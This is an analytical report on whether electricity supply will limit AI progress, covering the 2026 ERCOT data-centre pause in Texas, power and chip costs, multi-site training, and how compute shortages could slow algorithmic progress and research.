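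Equipment shortages add to the delay. Cope lists transformers, which change voltage, and switchgear, which cuts off faulty circuits, but she gives no waiting times. ERCOT's entry rules give some idea of how long the waits can be. On one route into Batch Zero, developers must make a legal declaration about their long-lead equipment, defined as items with lead times of 18 months or more. Manufacturers build large transformers to order for a particular voltage and site, so they can't ship one from stock. Until factories expand, more orders mean longer waits, and a manufacturer may hesitate to expand if it doubts the orders will last.

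Power plants take longer to add than data centres for similar reasons. A new gas plant needs large turbines, a fuel supply and an air-pollution permit, and often its own grid connection. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, for example, depends on three new gas plants, and EPRI reports that construction there will continue through 2030. Developers can sometimes shorten the wait by generating power on site, but they then have to wait for turbines or engines.

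### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and its regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, to audit every data centre seeking a grid connection before any could go ahead. The same day, ERCOT suspended the Batch Zero study and stopped allowing the largest sites to start drawing power. These measures were narrower than the freeze on all Texas data centres that some news reports described.

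| Site not yet drawing power | Effect of the August pause |
|---|---|
| Data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more | No approval to start drawing power; Batch Zero study on hold |
| Data centres and cryptocurrency mines from 25 MW to just under 75 MW | May still connect through their local utility, but must answer questions about their effect on the community |
| Other users of 75 MW or more, such as factories | ERCOT may still approve power; Batch Zero study on hold |

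The clearest effect was on 17 large sites, mostly data centres, that had passed every other check and lacked only ERCOT's final approval. Together they would draw up to 6,608 MW, about 7% of the state's record demand, but they would take about five years to reach that level, so the power held back in 2026 was much smaller. ERCOT's figures don't show how many of these sites already had chips installed. Chips in finished buildings without electricity would be direct evidence that power had become the limiting factor, but a half-built site may have lost little time.

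The delay could last longer for the projects behind them. Chad Seely, a senior ERCOT official, said the study would not be ready by April 2027 and gave no new date, according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026). An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies warned that the next state legislative session could delay the study further. To limit the disruption, ERCOT asked regulators to let some projects remain in its stability checks during the audit, and they agreed.

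Abbott added a second pause on 21 September, when he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. The agency resumed its work in mid-November. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause, although some reports took the agency's move to mean that Texas had ended the whole freeze. ERCOT must report its findings by 10 December, and the commissioners plan to discuss them on 17 December. If they end the grid pause that day, it will have lasted four and a half months.

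The pause only partly supports the argument. Abbott warned in *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) that growing demand could endanger the grid, but he also asked for information about water, noise, tax breaks and project ownership. A company that can't connect its data centre loses time whatever the reason, but officials can reverse a political decision much faster than utilities can build a power line.

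Political opposition may last, however. Residents from both parties had fought data centres across Texas during the year, according to HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). On 3 November, Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passed new laws. This makes it harder for developers to predict when they can connect, even where the grid has room.

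### How much of the queue is real

When Abbott ordered the audit, ERCOT had requests for about 474 GW, more than five times its record peak demand. About 90% of this was for data centres. As with AEP Ohio's queue, much of this may never be built. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

ERCOT's provisional sorting in September gives a better idea of what could be built.

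| ERCOT's category | Projects | Requested power |
|---|---|---|
| Base load, the top tier | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| Studied load, the second tier | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW |

ERCOT excluded about 61% of the power it sorted, but the rest is still very large for one state. The top tier alone equals nearly three-quarters of the record demand of a little over 90 GW, and its developers generally had to show more progress than the others. These projects may also fall short of their plans, and some are not data centres.

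The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, expects companies to build half of the proposed data centres over 100 MW, and half of those to reach their planned capacity (*Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels*, 2026). It concludes that about 25% of the planned power will be in use. This estimate is probably a little low, because sites that miss their target would still use some power.

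Twenty-five percent of the two tiers that ERCOT kept is about 49 GW, more than half of the state's record demand. This calculation is rough because Uptime's estimate covers announced projects in general. ERCOT had already removed the weakest Texas requests, so the remaining projects may be more likely than average to be built. Even after this steep discount for speculative projects, Texas would have far more new demand than utilities normally plan for.

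Speculative requests can also slow real ones, because ERCOT staff have to check the documents and models for both and may plan lines for sites that never open. Developers who expect a long wait have a reason to apply early, which lengthens the queue further. The queue is therefore a fairly good sign of how much work the grid operator has to do, even if it overstates demand.

### Local shortages and a national one

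A data centre can run short of power even in a country that has plenty. EPRI puts total US generating capacity at about 1,300 GW, so even a 16 GW training run would need little more than 1% of it. In Memphis, xAI's first cluster, at 150 MW, accounted for about 5% of the local utility's peak demand. A 1 GW site could need a new substation and new high-voltage lines even if power plants elsewhere had spare capacity. EPRI thinks it may be extremely difficult to get more than a few gigawatts at one site.

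These local limits can delay a particular project, but to slow AI as a whole, they would have to occur in most of the places where developers could build. The Texas pause does not show that. The five largest planned sites on Epoch's list are all outside Texas, in Wisconsin, Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee.

The record of the largest projects is mixed too. Quartz reported in May 2026 that Epoch expected five gigawatt-scale data centres to open during the year. By November, only New Carlisle had passed 1 GW counting computing equipment alone. With a typical allowance for cooling and other overhead, Colossus 2 was at about 1.3 GW and Abilene at about 1 GW or slightly more, so at least three sites had reached or nearly reached gigawatt scale with more than a month left in the year.

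Delays also have other causes. Microsoft paused later phases of its Wisconsin campus in January 2025, and Epoch now expects the company to finish the site in 2028. EPRI does not attribute the pause to a lack of power. A company may slow construction because it expects less demand, wants to wait for newer chips or has changed its plans with a partner. A delayed project is evidence of a power shortage only if we know that the rest of it was ready and that the company would have used the electricity.

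## The case that electricity will not be the limit

People who doubt that electricity will limit AI mostly accept that grid connections are slow. But they argue that developers will pay whatever it takes to get power, because electricity is a small part of a data centre's cost. They also argue that a company can build in several places if it can't find enough power in one. They expect chips, money or construction time to run short first.

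### Epoch AI's analyses of power

Both sides of the debate use Epoch AI's data. Its August 2024 report, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year to the end of the decade. It covered four possible limits: power, chip manufacturing, the supply of training data, and a "latency wall", the minimum time a training run needs because some delays in the computation are unavoidable.

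According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the researchers found that power and chip production were the biggest obstacles. They still thought a developer could train a model by 2030 with about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. They expected that by then a training run with a single local power supply could get 1 to 5 GW, and one spread over a wide area could get 2 to 45 GW. The trend could therefore continue even if power is one of the two tightest limits.

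Epoch's next estimates were similar. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* describes Epoch's April 2025 forecast that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW of power. Epoch thought companies could probably get the chips and the money but was less sure about the power. Later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concluded that growth in compute, investment and energy would probably continue to 2030. It listed energy, chip supply, regulation and a loss of investor confidence among the credible reasons that growth might slow.

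*Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, a December 2025 Epoch AI newsletter by Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman and two colleagues, took the firmer position that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. In July 2026, Ostrovsky wrote for Epoch that American electricity production would "probably" keep up with data centres.

One of his reasons is that American power suppliers had little incentive to build more, so decades without growth in generation don't show that they can't. Demand hasn't grown either, and after inflation the price of electricity has stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s.

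*The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, supports part of this view. The think tank judges that the country has the technical ability to produce the extra gas and build the pipelines and power plants, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory.

However, the electricity industry may take years to relearn how to grow, because it has not had to recently. Ostrovsky estimates that American AI data centres could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues, while all of American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025. He notes that the country has not seen growth like this since the 1980s.

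### What electricity costs compared with chips

Ostrovsky's main economic argument is that operators who can afford the chips can probably afford the power. At an illustrative price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a data centre that draws 1 GW all year costs about $0.7 billion.

Estimates of the cost of building and equipping the same gigawatt vary widely, but all are far higher. Epoch's 2030 supercomputer would cost $22 billion per gigawatt. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, puts OpenAI's 1.2 GW Stargate campus in Abilene at well over $40 billion, or at least $33 billion per gigawatt. The whole Stargate programme, at $500 billion for just over 9 GW, comes to about $55 billion per gigawatt.

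To compare a one-off cost with a yearly bill, the table spreads the capital cost evenly over five years.

| Project | Capital cost per GW | Capital cost per GW per year | Electricity's share of the yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's projected 2030 supercomputer | $22 billion | $4.4 billion | 14% |
| Stargate, Abilene | $33 billion | $6.7 billion | 10% |
| Stargate, all US sites | $55 billion | $11 billion | 6% |

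The last column also shows how much the total would rise if the price of electricity doubled, which for Abilene is about 10% a year. That percentage would be smaller if the total included interest and staff. It would be larger if the equipment and buildings were assumed to last longer, and buildings do outlast chips. But even if everything at Abilene lasted ten years, doubling the price would add only about 17%.

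Waiting for power is also expensive. On the same assumptions, a gigawatt of idle equipment at Abilene loses about $560 million of its value each month, or four-fifths of a year's electricity bill. A developer that could start six months sooner by paying double for electricity would save $3.3 billion, enough to cover the higher price for nearly five years. A developer that can postpone delivery of its chips would save less, but waiting would still deprive it of six months of income.

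The rising cost of power plants is unlikely to make developers cancel large AI data centers. Matt O'Connor of the investment firm Carlyle, quoted in Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook*, said the average cost of building a gas plant had risen from about $1,000 per kilowatt a decade ago to more than $3,000. At $3,000 per kilowatt, a 1 GW plant costs $3 billion, less than a tenth of what OpenAI and its partners are paying per gigawatt at Abilene. The increase adds about 6% to the cost of such a project.

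### Why paying more may not bring power sooner

The same increase also shows the weakness of the cost argument. Gas plants now cost three times as much, and turbine makers still have a backlog of several years. When a factory is already producing all it can, a higher bid changes who gets the next turbine, but the total supply grows only when manufacturers expand.

A single company may get enough power by moving ahead of other buyers. AI developers as a group can also outbid utilities and other industries for turbines, so the supply available to AI could grow faster than the total supply. Some developers also accept equipment they would not otherwise choose. xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days by installing gas turbines, which reportedly lacked pollution controls.

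Money helps less with the grid. New power plants also have to wait to connect, and in 2023 the median wait was more than five years, according to CSIS's *The AI Power Surge*. Gillett thinks America has enough electricity for its data centres but has trouble delivering it to them. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the grid would have room for 76 GW of new demand if data centres cut their annual use by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peak times, but he adds that they would already be doing this if it were easy.

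The cost argument is a good answer to the worry that expensive electricity will stop AI, but most people who worry about power are worried about how long it takes to get. Samantha Gross of the Brookings Institution, a policy institute, says in Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk as Key to AI Race* that the industry talks about "time to power" because that sets its pace. Webster and Willey (2026) write in *Powering AI* that electricity is already a bottleneck for American data centres. A developer could agree that it is a bottleneck and still be willing to pay five times the normal price.

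### Training one model at several sites

EPRI expects the largest training run of 2030 to need 4 to 16 GW, while Epoch expected in 2024 that a single site would get no more than 5 GW. The largest American power plant can generate about 7 GW. If companies want 10 GW runs, they will probably have to divide them between sites.

In each training step, the model processes a large batch of data, and the chips calculate adjustments to every parameter, called gradients, that would improve the model's performance. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes the simplest way to split this work between sites. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. The sites then combine their gradients and all make the same update, which keeps the copies identical.

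Developers can also divide a single layer of the model among several chips, or put different layers on different chips. Chips that share a layer must exchange results many times within each step, so engineers keep them close together. Splitting the batch requires much less communication. The sites exchange one number per parameter at each step, and the training data can stay where it is. The time this takes is roughly:

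seconds per exchange = parameters × bits per number ÷ bits per second

A model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, contains 16 trillion bits. A dedicated connection carrying 10 trillion bits per second would send them in 1.6 seconds. Common methods for combining gradients from many sites send nearly twice as much data, but part of the transfer can happen while the chips are still calculating. Distance adds little delay, since light crosses 4,800 km of optical fibre in about 24 milliseconds.

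Home internet connections upload only around 60 million bits per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, so one exchange would take three days. Volunteers who train models over these connections therefore have to send far less data. Their projects have been growing about 20-fold a year, but Epoch doubts that they will gather as much compute as a frontier developer this decade.

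Companies with their own data centres have gone further. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses. AIgazine's *Decentralized AI Training* reports that Nvidia showed it could train Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, in data centres 1,000 km apart with no meaningful loss of performance. Epoch has also sketched how a developer could spread a much larger run, using 10 GW, over a dozen sites across thousands of kilometres. Nobody has built such a network, and Epoch expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts first, which suggests that developers would prefer not to split a run.

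Only the biggest training runs need any of this. Companies can serve customers from many places and run smaller experiments wherever they have spare chips. In 2025 Epoch estimated that training, experiments and inference each took about a third of AI's power, which gives model development a larger share than the Berkeley laboratory estimated for 2024.

Spreading the work across sites helps with local shortages but does not reduce the total power needed. Ten 1 GW sites need ten grid connections. Each may be easier to get than a single 10 GW connection, but they could all face the same shortage of transformers.

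### Chips and money

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Manufacturers place the two side by side and connect them in a process called advanced packaging. According to The Decoder, Epoch concluded in 2024 that packaging and high-bandwidth memory were the limits on chip production. If either is short, making more processors does not give data centres more working chips. This finding is two years old, so it is weak evidence of what is scarcest now.

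CSIS compared chips, money and power in a single model. It used three scenarios for how long the rapid growth in AI investment that began in 2023 would last: two years, like the dot-com boom; five years, like the spread of personal computers; or eight years or more, like the Second Industrial Revolution of 1870–1914. The model calculates from the amount invested how many chips companies could buy, assuming the cost of a given amount of computing falls 48% a year. It then calculates how much power those chips would use, assuming the power needed for that computing falls 28% a year.

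In the longest scenario, companies spend $2.35 trillion by 2030. CSIS judged each of the three inputs separately.

| Possible limit | Needed in 2030 | Compared with | CSIS's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $430 billion a year in interest and depreciation | $7.3 trillion for all US businesses, if past growth continues | Manageable |
| Chips | 159 million, counted as Nvidia H100s | 300–900 million that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could make | Plausible |
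| Power | 84 GW | 745 GW, US peak demand in 2024 | The most serious obstacle |

CSIS calculated that AI could cover the $430 billion in spending if it made American software engineers 42% more productive. That makes the spending conceivable, but investors still have to expect gains of that size.

Relative to existing supply, chips look like the tightest limit. AI would need between 15% and 50% of TSMC's capacity, but power equal to only about 11% of the country's peak demand. The model counts silicon wafers but not memory or packaging, so chips may be scarcer than it estimates. CSIS still considers power the bigger problem because utilities add capacity slowly. TSMC can shift capacity from other customers to AI companies, but utilities cannot simply cut off homes and factories.

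But CSIS did not estimate how much power suppliers could add by 2030. It listed the causes of delay and judged them serious. A companion CSIS paper, *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, takes as its premise that electricity is the "most acutely binding constraint". Neither paper compares a forecast of demand with a forecast of supply.

The scenarios also show how funding could limit data-centre growth. If the boom ended in 2028, as in the personal-computer scenario, investment would slow before data centres needed the full 84 GW. The boom has already outlasted the two-year scenario. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) reports that companies now spend an estimated $800 billion a year on data centres.

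### Construction lead times

Another possible cause of a slowdown is that larger projects take longer, whichever input they need. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using what it produces. Buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes around half a year. A new data centre usually takes one to two years, a large power plant two to three, and a new chip factory four to five.

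These delays matter more because investors are reluctant to commit everything at once. They would rather pay for a tenfold expansion, see whether it earns money, and then decide on the next. If each expansion takes longer, they must also wait longer to decide. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch's best guess is that longer lead times would push this back to about 2035. Epoch acknowledges that the effect could be smaller, because some companies build unusually fast and can start applying for permits before they have all the money.

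This explanation overlaps with the argument about power, because Epoch estimates that power plants become a constraint at investments of $10 billion to $30 billion, while companies need new chip factories only at around $300 billion. Building power plants is therefore one of the first long delays a growing company faces. Large American plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Epoch chose a figure near the low end of that range and assumed that demand from AI would help clear some of the obstacles. That assumption looks optimistic given the turbine backlog.

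Horton, who worked on energy policy for the British government, accepts that projects take years to build but concludes that companies need to invest much more in energy now if they want AI to keep improving into the 2030s. Analysts project that American AI data centres will grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030. Another tenfold rise by 2035 would bring them to 500 GW, which would take more electricity than all American customers buy today. Epoch's estimate of lead times makes it less likely that demand will grow that fast. Still, most of the case against a power limit relies on forecasts that stop at 2030, and it is much weaker for the decade after.

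### How to tell which limit sets the pace

Shortages of power, chips and money would each leave different signs.

| What to observe | If power is the limit | If chips are the limit | If money is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly delivered chips | Wait for a site with power | Go into use at once | Companies order fewer |
| Data-centre space with power | Scarce and expensive | Empty while operators wait for chips | Available and cheaper |
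| Older, less efficient chips | Companies replace them early to free up power | Companies keep them running | Companies keep them running |
| Large training runs | Companies split them between sites even when they would prefer one | Smaller than the sites could support | Companies postpone or shrink them |

These signs can be hard to read because companies plan ahead. A developer that expects to wait two years for a grid connection will order its chips to arrive in two years, so no unused chips pile up even though the wait for power determined the schedule. The developer's plan from before it knew about the wait would be better evidence than a count of its unused chips.

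Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 finding listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If efficiency improved at its usual 40% a year, the power used by that capacity nearly doubled, so electricity has not stopped the expansion. But capacity might have grown faster with more power available, so recent growth also leaves open whether electricity will be the limit.

Comparing places with different amounts of spare power could help show whether electricity is the main limit. If it is, developers with equal access to chips and money should expand faster where power is plentiful. Goldman Sachs analysts, quoted by Energy Connects, expect China's spare power capacity in 2030 to be more than three times the whole world's data-centre demand. But Chinese and American companies do not have equal access to chips, so comparing American regions, or countries that can buy the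 same chips, would be more informative. Companies could provide more direct evidence by publishing how long their chips sit unused after delivery, and why.

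## How much a power shortage would slow AI research

Idle chips would show that a lack of power was delaying data centres, but research would not necessarily slow by the same amount. A company that gets half the electricity it planned for can install more efficient chips, shift computing capacity to research from its other work, or rent capacity from someone else. Its researchers can also look for methods that need less computation.

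### From less power to slower progress

A company's compute depends on its power supply multiplied by the work its chips do per watt. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, reaching 1.9 GW, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its compute grew faster, roughly quadrupling each year, because newer chips did about a third more work per watt. If its power had grown only 1.5-fold a year, its compute would have doubled each year. With no extra power, its compute could have grown by about a third a year, but only if OpenAI had replaced its old chips.

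With less compute, researchers run fewer or smaller experiments, or the company trains a smaller final model. As Denain and Wu explain for Epoch AI, companies also use research compute to generate synthetic training data. Companies can cut some research compute and keep the final run, but they would then start an expensive run knowing less about what works.

The step from compute to capability is harder to measure. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a measure called the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes half the time. Their model has two parts:

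- The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.
- Algorithmic efficiency improves through experiments, but ideas get harder to find, so steady improvement takes steadily more experimental compute.

If training and experiments keep their shares of total compute, a slowdown in compute growth slows the growth of both. Halving the growth rate of compute, for example from fourfold to twofold a year, would then halve the growth rate of the time horizon. If the company's staff kept growing at OpenAI's recent rate, the time horizon's growth rate would fall by about 45% instead.

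Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending forecasts, which imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. AI systems would then succeed at month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay for 80% reliability is seven years, because more of the progress needed falls after the slowdown begins. These delays are probably too long, since their forecast is based on the trend up to 2025 and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found much faster growth since 2024.

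To test part of their model, Whitfill and colleagues compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of openly available models. Within each family, the developers used nearly the same methods and mainly changed the amount of compute. The time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, but the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. If that levelling off is real, the delay for week-long tasks would be seven years instead of two. The test does not cover the assumption that experimental compute sets the pace of algorithmic progress.

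### How a leading laboratory can keep growing

Even if the world's total compute stopped growing, a leading laboratory could expand by taking a larger share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. These two, xAI, and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta probably used less than half in total. Much of the rest probably went to smaller AI companies, recommendation systems, and models for images or biology.

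Companies can quickly get more of this capacity by renting it from each other. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for part of its Colossus 2 data centre and all of Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Renting Colossus 1 gave Anthropic more compute without a new grid connection, but left xAI with less compute.

Epoch AI illustrates how long this reserve could last with an example of two companies that start with a 20% share of the world's compute. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. In a power shortage, the total would grow more slowly, so the reserve would run out sooner. The table extends this calculation.

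| Yearly growth in the world's AI compute | Years until the two companies would need all of it |
|---|---|
| 3 times, as in 2025 | 5.6 |
| 2 times | 2.3 |
| 1.4 times (no extra power, chips 40% more efficient each year) | 1.5 |
| None | 1.2 |

These are upper limits, because other users would never give up everything. The five largest developers also compete with one another. If together they had just under half of the total at the end of 2025 and their share grew at the same rate, they would need the entire total during 2028.

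The two leading AI companies are still expanding fast. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed Anthropic's spending on compute as growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though spending is only a rough guide to compute because prices change. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch does not expect progress to stop suddenly when the leaders have no more capacity to take over from other users, because companies could keep adding chips at a constant level of spending and doing research with the chips they have.

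A company can also move compute from inference to research. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, so using all of it for research would double its research compute. That would leave OpenAI with no products to sell, and at fourfold growth a year, it would replace only six months of expansion.

Serving customers has sometimes left less compute for research. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had moved capacity away from research teams so that ChatGPT users could generate images, which he called "sacrificing the future for the present", according to Inc.'s *OpenAI just killed Sora and it's all Anthropic's fault*. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video app, which used a lot of compute. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that all the frontier companies were short of processing power for both research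 and commercial work. Competition between the two may get worse, because demand for model output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

A company can protect its largest training run by cutting other experiments. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that laboratories could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one to two years this way, even if their total compute grew more slowly. They can also train for longer, which has provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI expects longer runs to reach their useful limit around 2027. A shortage would therefore show in the largest runs only after researchers had already given up many experiments.

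### How much progress comes from better algorithms

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less training compute. Researchers often multiply training compute by this gain in efficiency to get "effective compute".

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 each year. They used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. Growth in compute improved performance even more over the same period.

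Later estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects several, including a 2025 estimate of six times a year. Its author's best guess is ten times a year, including post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher estimate. However, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives only 1.6 times a year.

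| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data and model size (Gundlach) | 1.6 times | Not stated |
| Main training run, 2012–2023 (Ho and colleagues) | About 3 times | 1.5 to 64 times, on updated data |
| METR time horizon (Whitfill and colleagues) | 3.5 times | 2 to 37 times |
| Mostly the main training run, 2025 estimate | 6 times | 2 to 50 times |
| All training, including post-training (Epoch author's guess) | 10 times | 2 to 50 times |
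| Catching up with an earlier model (MIRI) | 60 times | Not stated |

These estimates measure different things. MIRI's measures how little compute later developers need to match a capability that someone has already reached. Later developers have an advantage because they can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. But someone has to train the larger model first, so a high catch-up rate is weak evidence that the most capable models would keep improving without more power.

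Gundlach's estimate leaves out improvements in data, which Epoch AI suspects account for much of the gain. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year before its article without much growth in training compute, probably because developers had better data. This is one of the better reasons to expect progress to continue under a power limit. Still, companies use compute to make and test synthetic data, so some of the compute may have moved from training to other research.

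Most of these estimates also come from a time when compute was growing quickly, so they do not show how fast algorithms would improve if that growth slowed.

### Whether better algorithms need more compute

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the main evidence that researchers can find good algorithms without much compute. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two prominent open models, and estimated the compute used in the original research on each. About half would have been possible with only the number of operations used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with only eight H100 GPUs. A quarter required almost no training, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

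*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes a similar argument, noting that the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the frontier with DeepSeek-V3 despite limits on the hardware it could use.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reached a less hopeful conclusion from experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a low level of performance, and one twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Extrapolating this trend to the compute developers used in 2023, they estimated an efficiency gain of several hundred times.

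Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and a later change in how developers balance model size against training data. Both changes help much more in large training runs than in small ones. If this pattern holds, much of what looks like steady invention comes from a few old ideas that help more as developers scale up. Gundlach and colleagues warn that energy constraints could therefore slow algorithmic progress as well as training.

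The two findings are compatible, because Barnett measured the compute needed to develop an idea, while Gundlach and colleagues measured the compute needed to get its full benefit. For example, the Transformer's inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight GPUs, but most of the Transformer's advantage appeared only in much larger runs. A power shortage could therefore reduce how much developers gain from new ideas, even if researchers kept having good ones.

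In a shortage, researchers might also have trouble recognising good innovations. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Barnett counts only the experiments in published papers, which leaves out failures, later tests at scale and secret work at the leading laboratories. Even among the published innovations that took significant compute, the compute used rose about 2.5-fold a year.

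Gundlach and colleagues used models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated the results to runs about 100,000 times larger. That makes their exact figures doubtful, although it is well established that some designs scale better than others.

More or better researchers might also make up for missing compute by choosing experiments more carefully. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked at how four AI companies combined staff and compute as the prices of each changed. Researchers could easily replace compute in one version of their model, but hardly at all in the version that counts how many experiments a company can run at close to frontier scale. The data are too limited to show which version is right, with only 27 yearly observations, several of them partly guesswork.

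AI systems may eventually do much of AI research themselves. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that there is a good chance a shortage of compute would not hold them back. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI does not yet raise research productivity enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more compute or staff. Acceleration without them would require each one-point gain on Epoch's index of AI capabilities to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. The paper roughly estimates that each point has recently raised it by 9%, though this figure seems to be rising.

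### An example

Suppose a laboratory's compute grows fivefold a year and its algorithmic efficiency threefold, until a power shortage cuts the growth of compute to 2.5-fold a year. If chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year and training runs stay the same length, the laboratory's power use would still nearly double every year, growing 1.8-fold instead of 3.6-fold.

If algorithms keep improving at the same rate, effective compute grows 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 times a year instead of 5 × 3 = 15 times. Capability tends to rise by a similar amount each time effective compute multiplies by the same factor, so progress should be compared using logarithms. Since log 7.5 ÷ log 15 = 0.74, progress slows by about a quarter.

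Suppose algorithmic progress depends on compute the way Whitfill and colleagues assume. If fivefold growth in compute brings a threefold gain in algorithms, then 2.5-fold growth brings a gain of about 1.9 times.

| Case | Compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Time to make three years' normal progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortage | 5 times | 3 times | 15 times | 3 years |
| Shortage, algorithms unaffected | 2.5 times | 3 times | 7.5 times | 4 years |
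| Shortage, algorithms slow too | 2.5 times | 1.9 times | 4.7 times | 5.3 years |

The shortage would therefore delay progress by one year if algorithms can keep improving without growing compute, and by more than two years if they can't. The rate of algorithmic progress is disputed, but it affects the delay less. If algorithms improved sixfold a year and the shortage did not affect them, the same progress would take 3.8 years. If they improved 1.6-fold a year, it would take 4.5 years. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, it would take 5.3 years at any of these starting rates.

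The gap widens in a severe shortage. If the laboratory got no additional power and its compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, three years' progress would take 5.7 years assuming algorithmic progress was unaffected, and about 14 years assuming it depended on compute. The actual time would probably fall between the two, since some innovations need large experiments and others don't. A laboratory that could take compute from other users would also slow down later.

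### Who would feel it first

Academic groups and start-ups would probably feel a general shortage before the largest laboratories, because many of them rent GPUs and have less money to outbid others. By May 2026, the hourly cost of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, and Epoch AI thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the likely cause. At the higher price, a university group with a fixed budget would get about 23% fewer GPU-hours. A start-up may be able to raise more money, but if it sells an AI product, it also has to pay more to serve its customers.

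The effect depends on the project. Someone testing a new method on eight GPUs may only have to wait longer, while someone studying how methods behave at large scale may have to drop the question. Most researchers in CSET's 2022 survey had already revised projects because they lacked compute. More recently, according to Epoch's author, who spoke to Gundlach, a lack of compute kept the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues small, which is the main reason their results are uncertain.

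Large laboratories also get more out of new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training has become thousands of times more efficient since 2012 for frontier developers, but only about 20 times more efficient for very small training runs. A shortage that moved compute from small groups to large companies would widen this gap.

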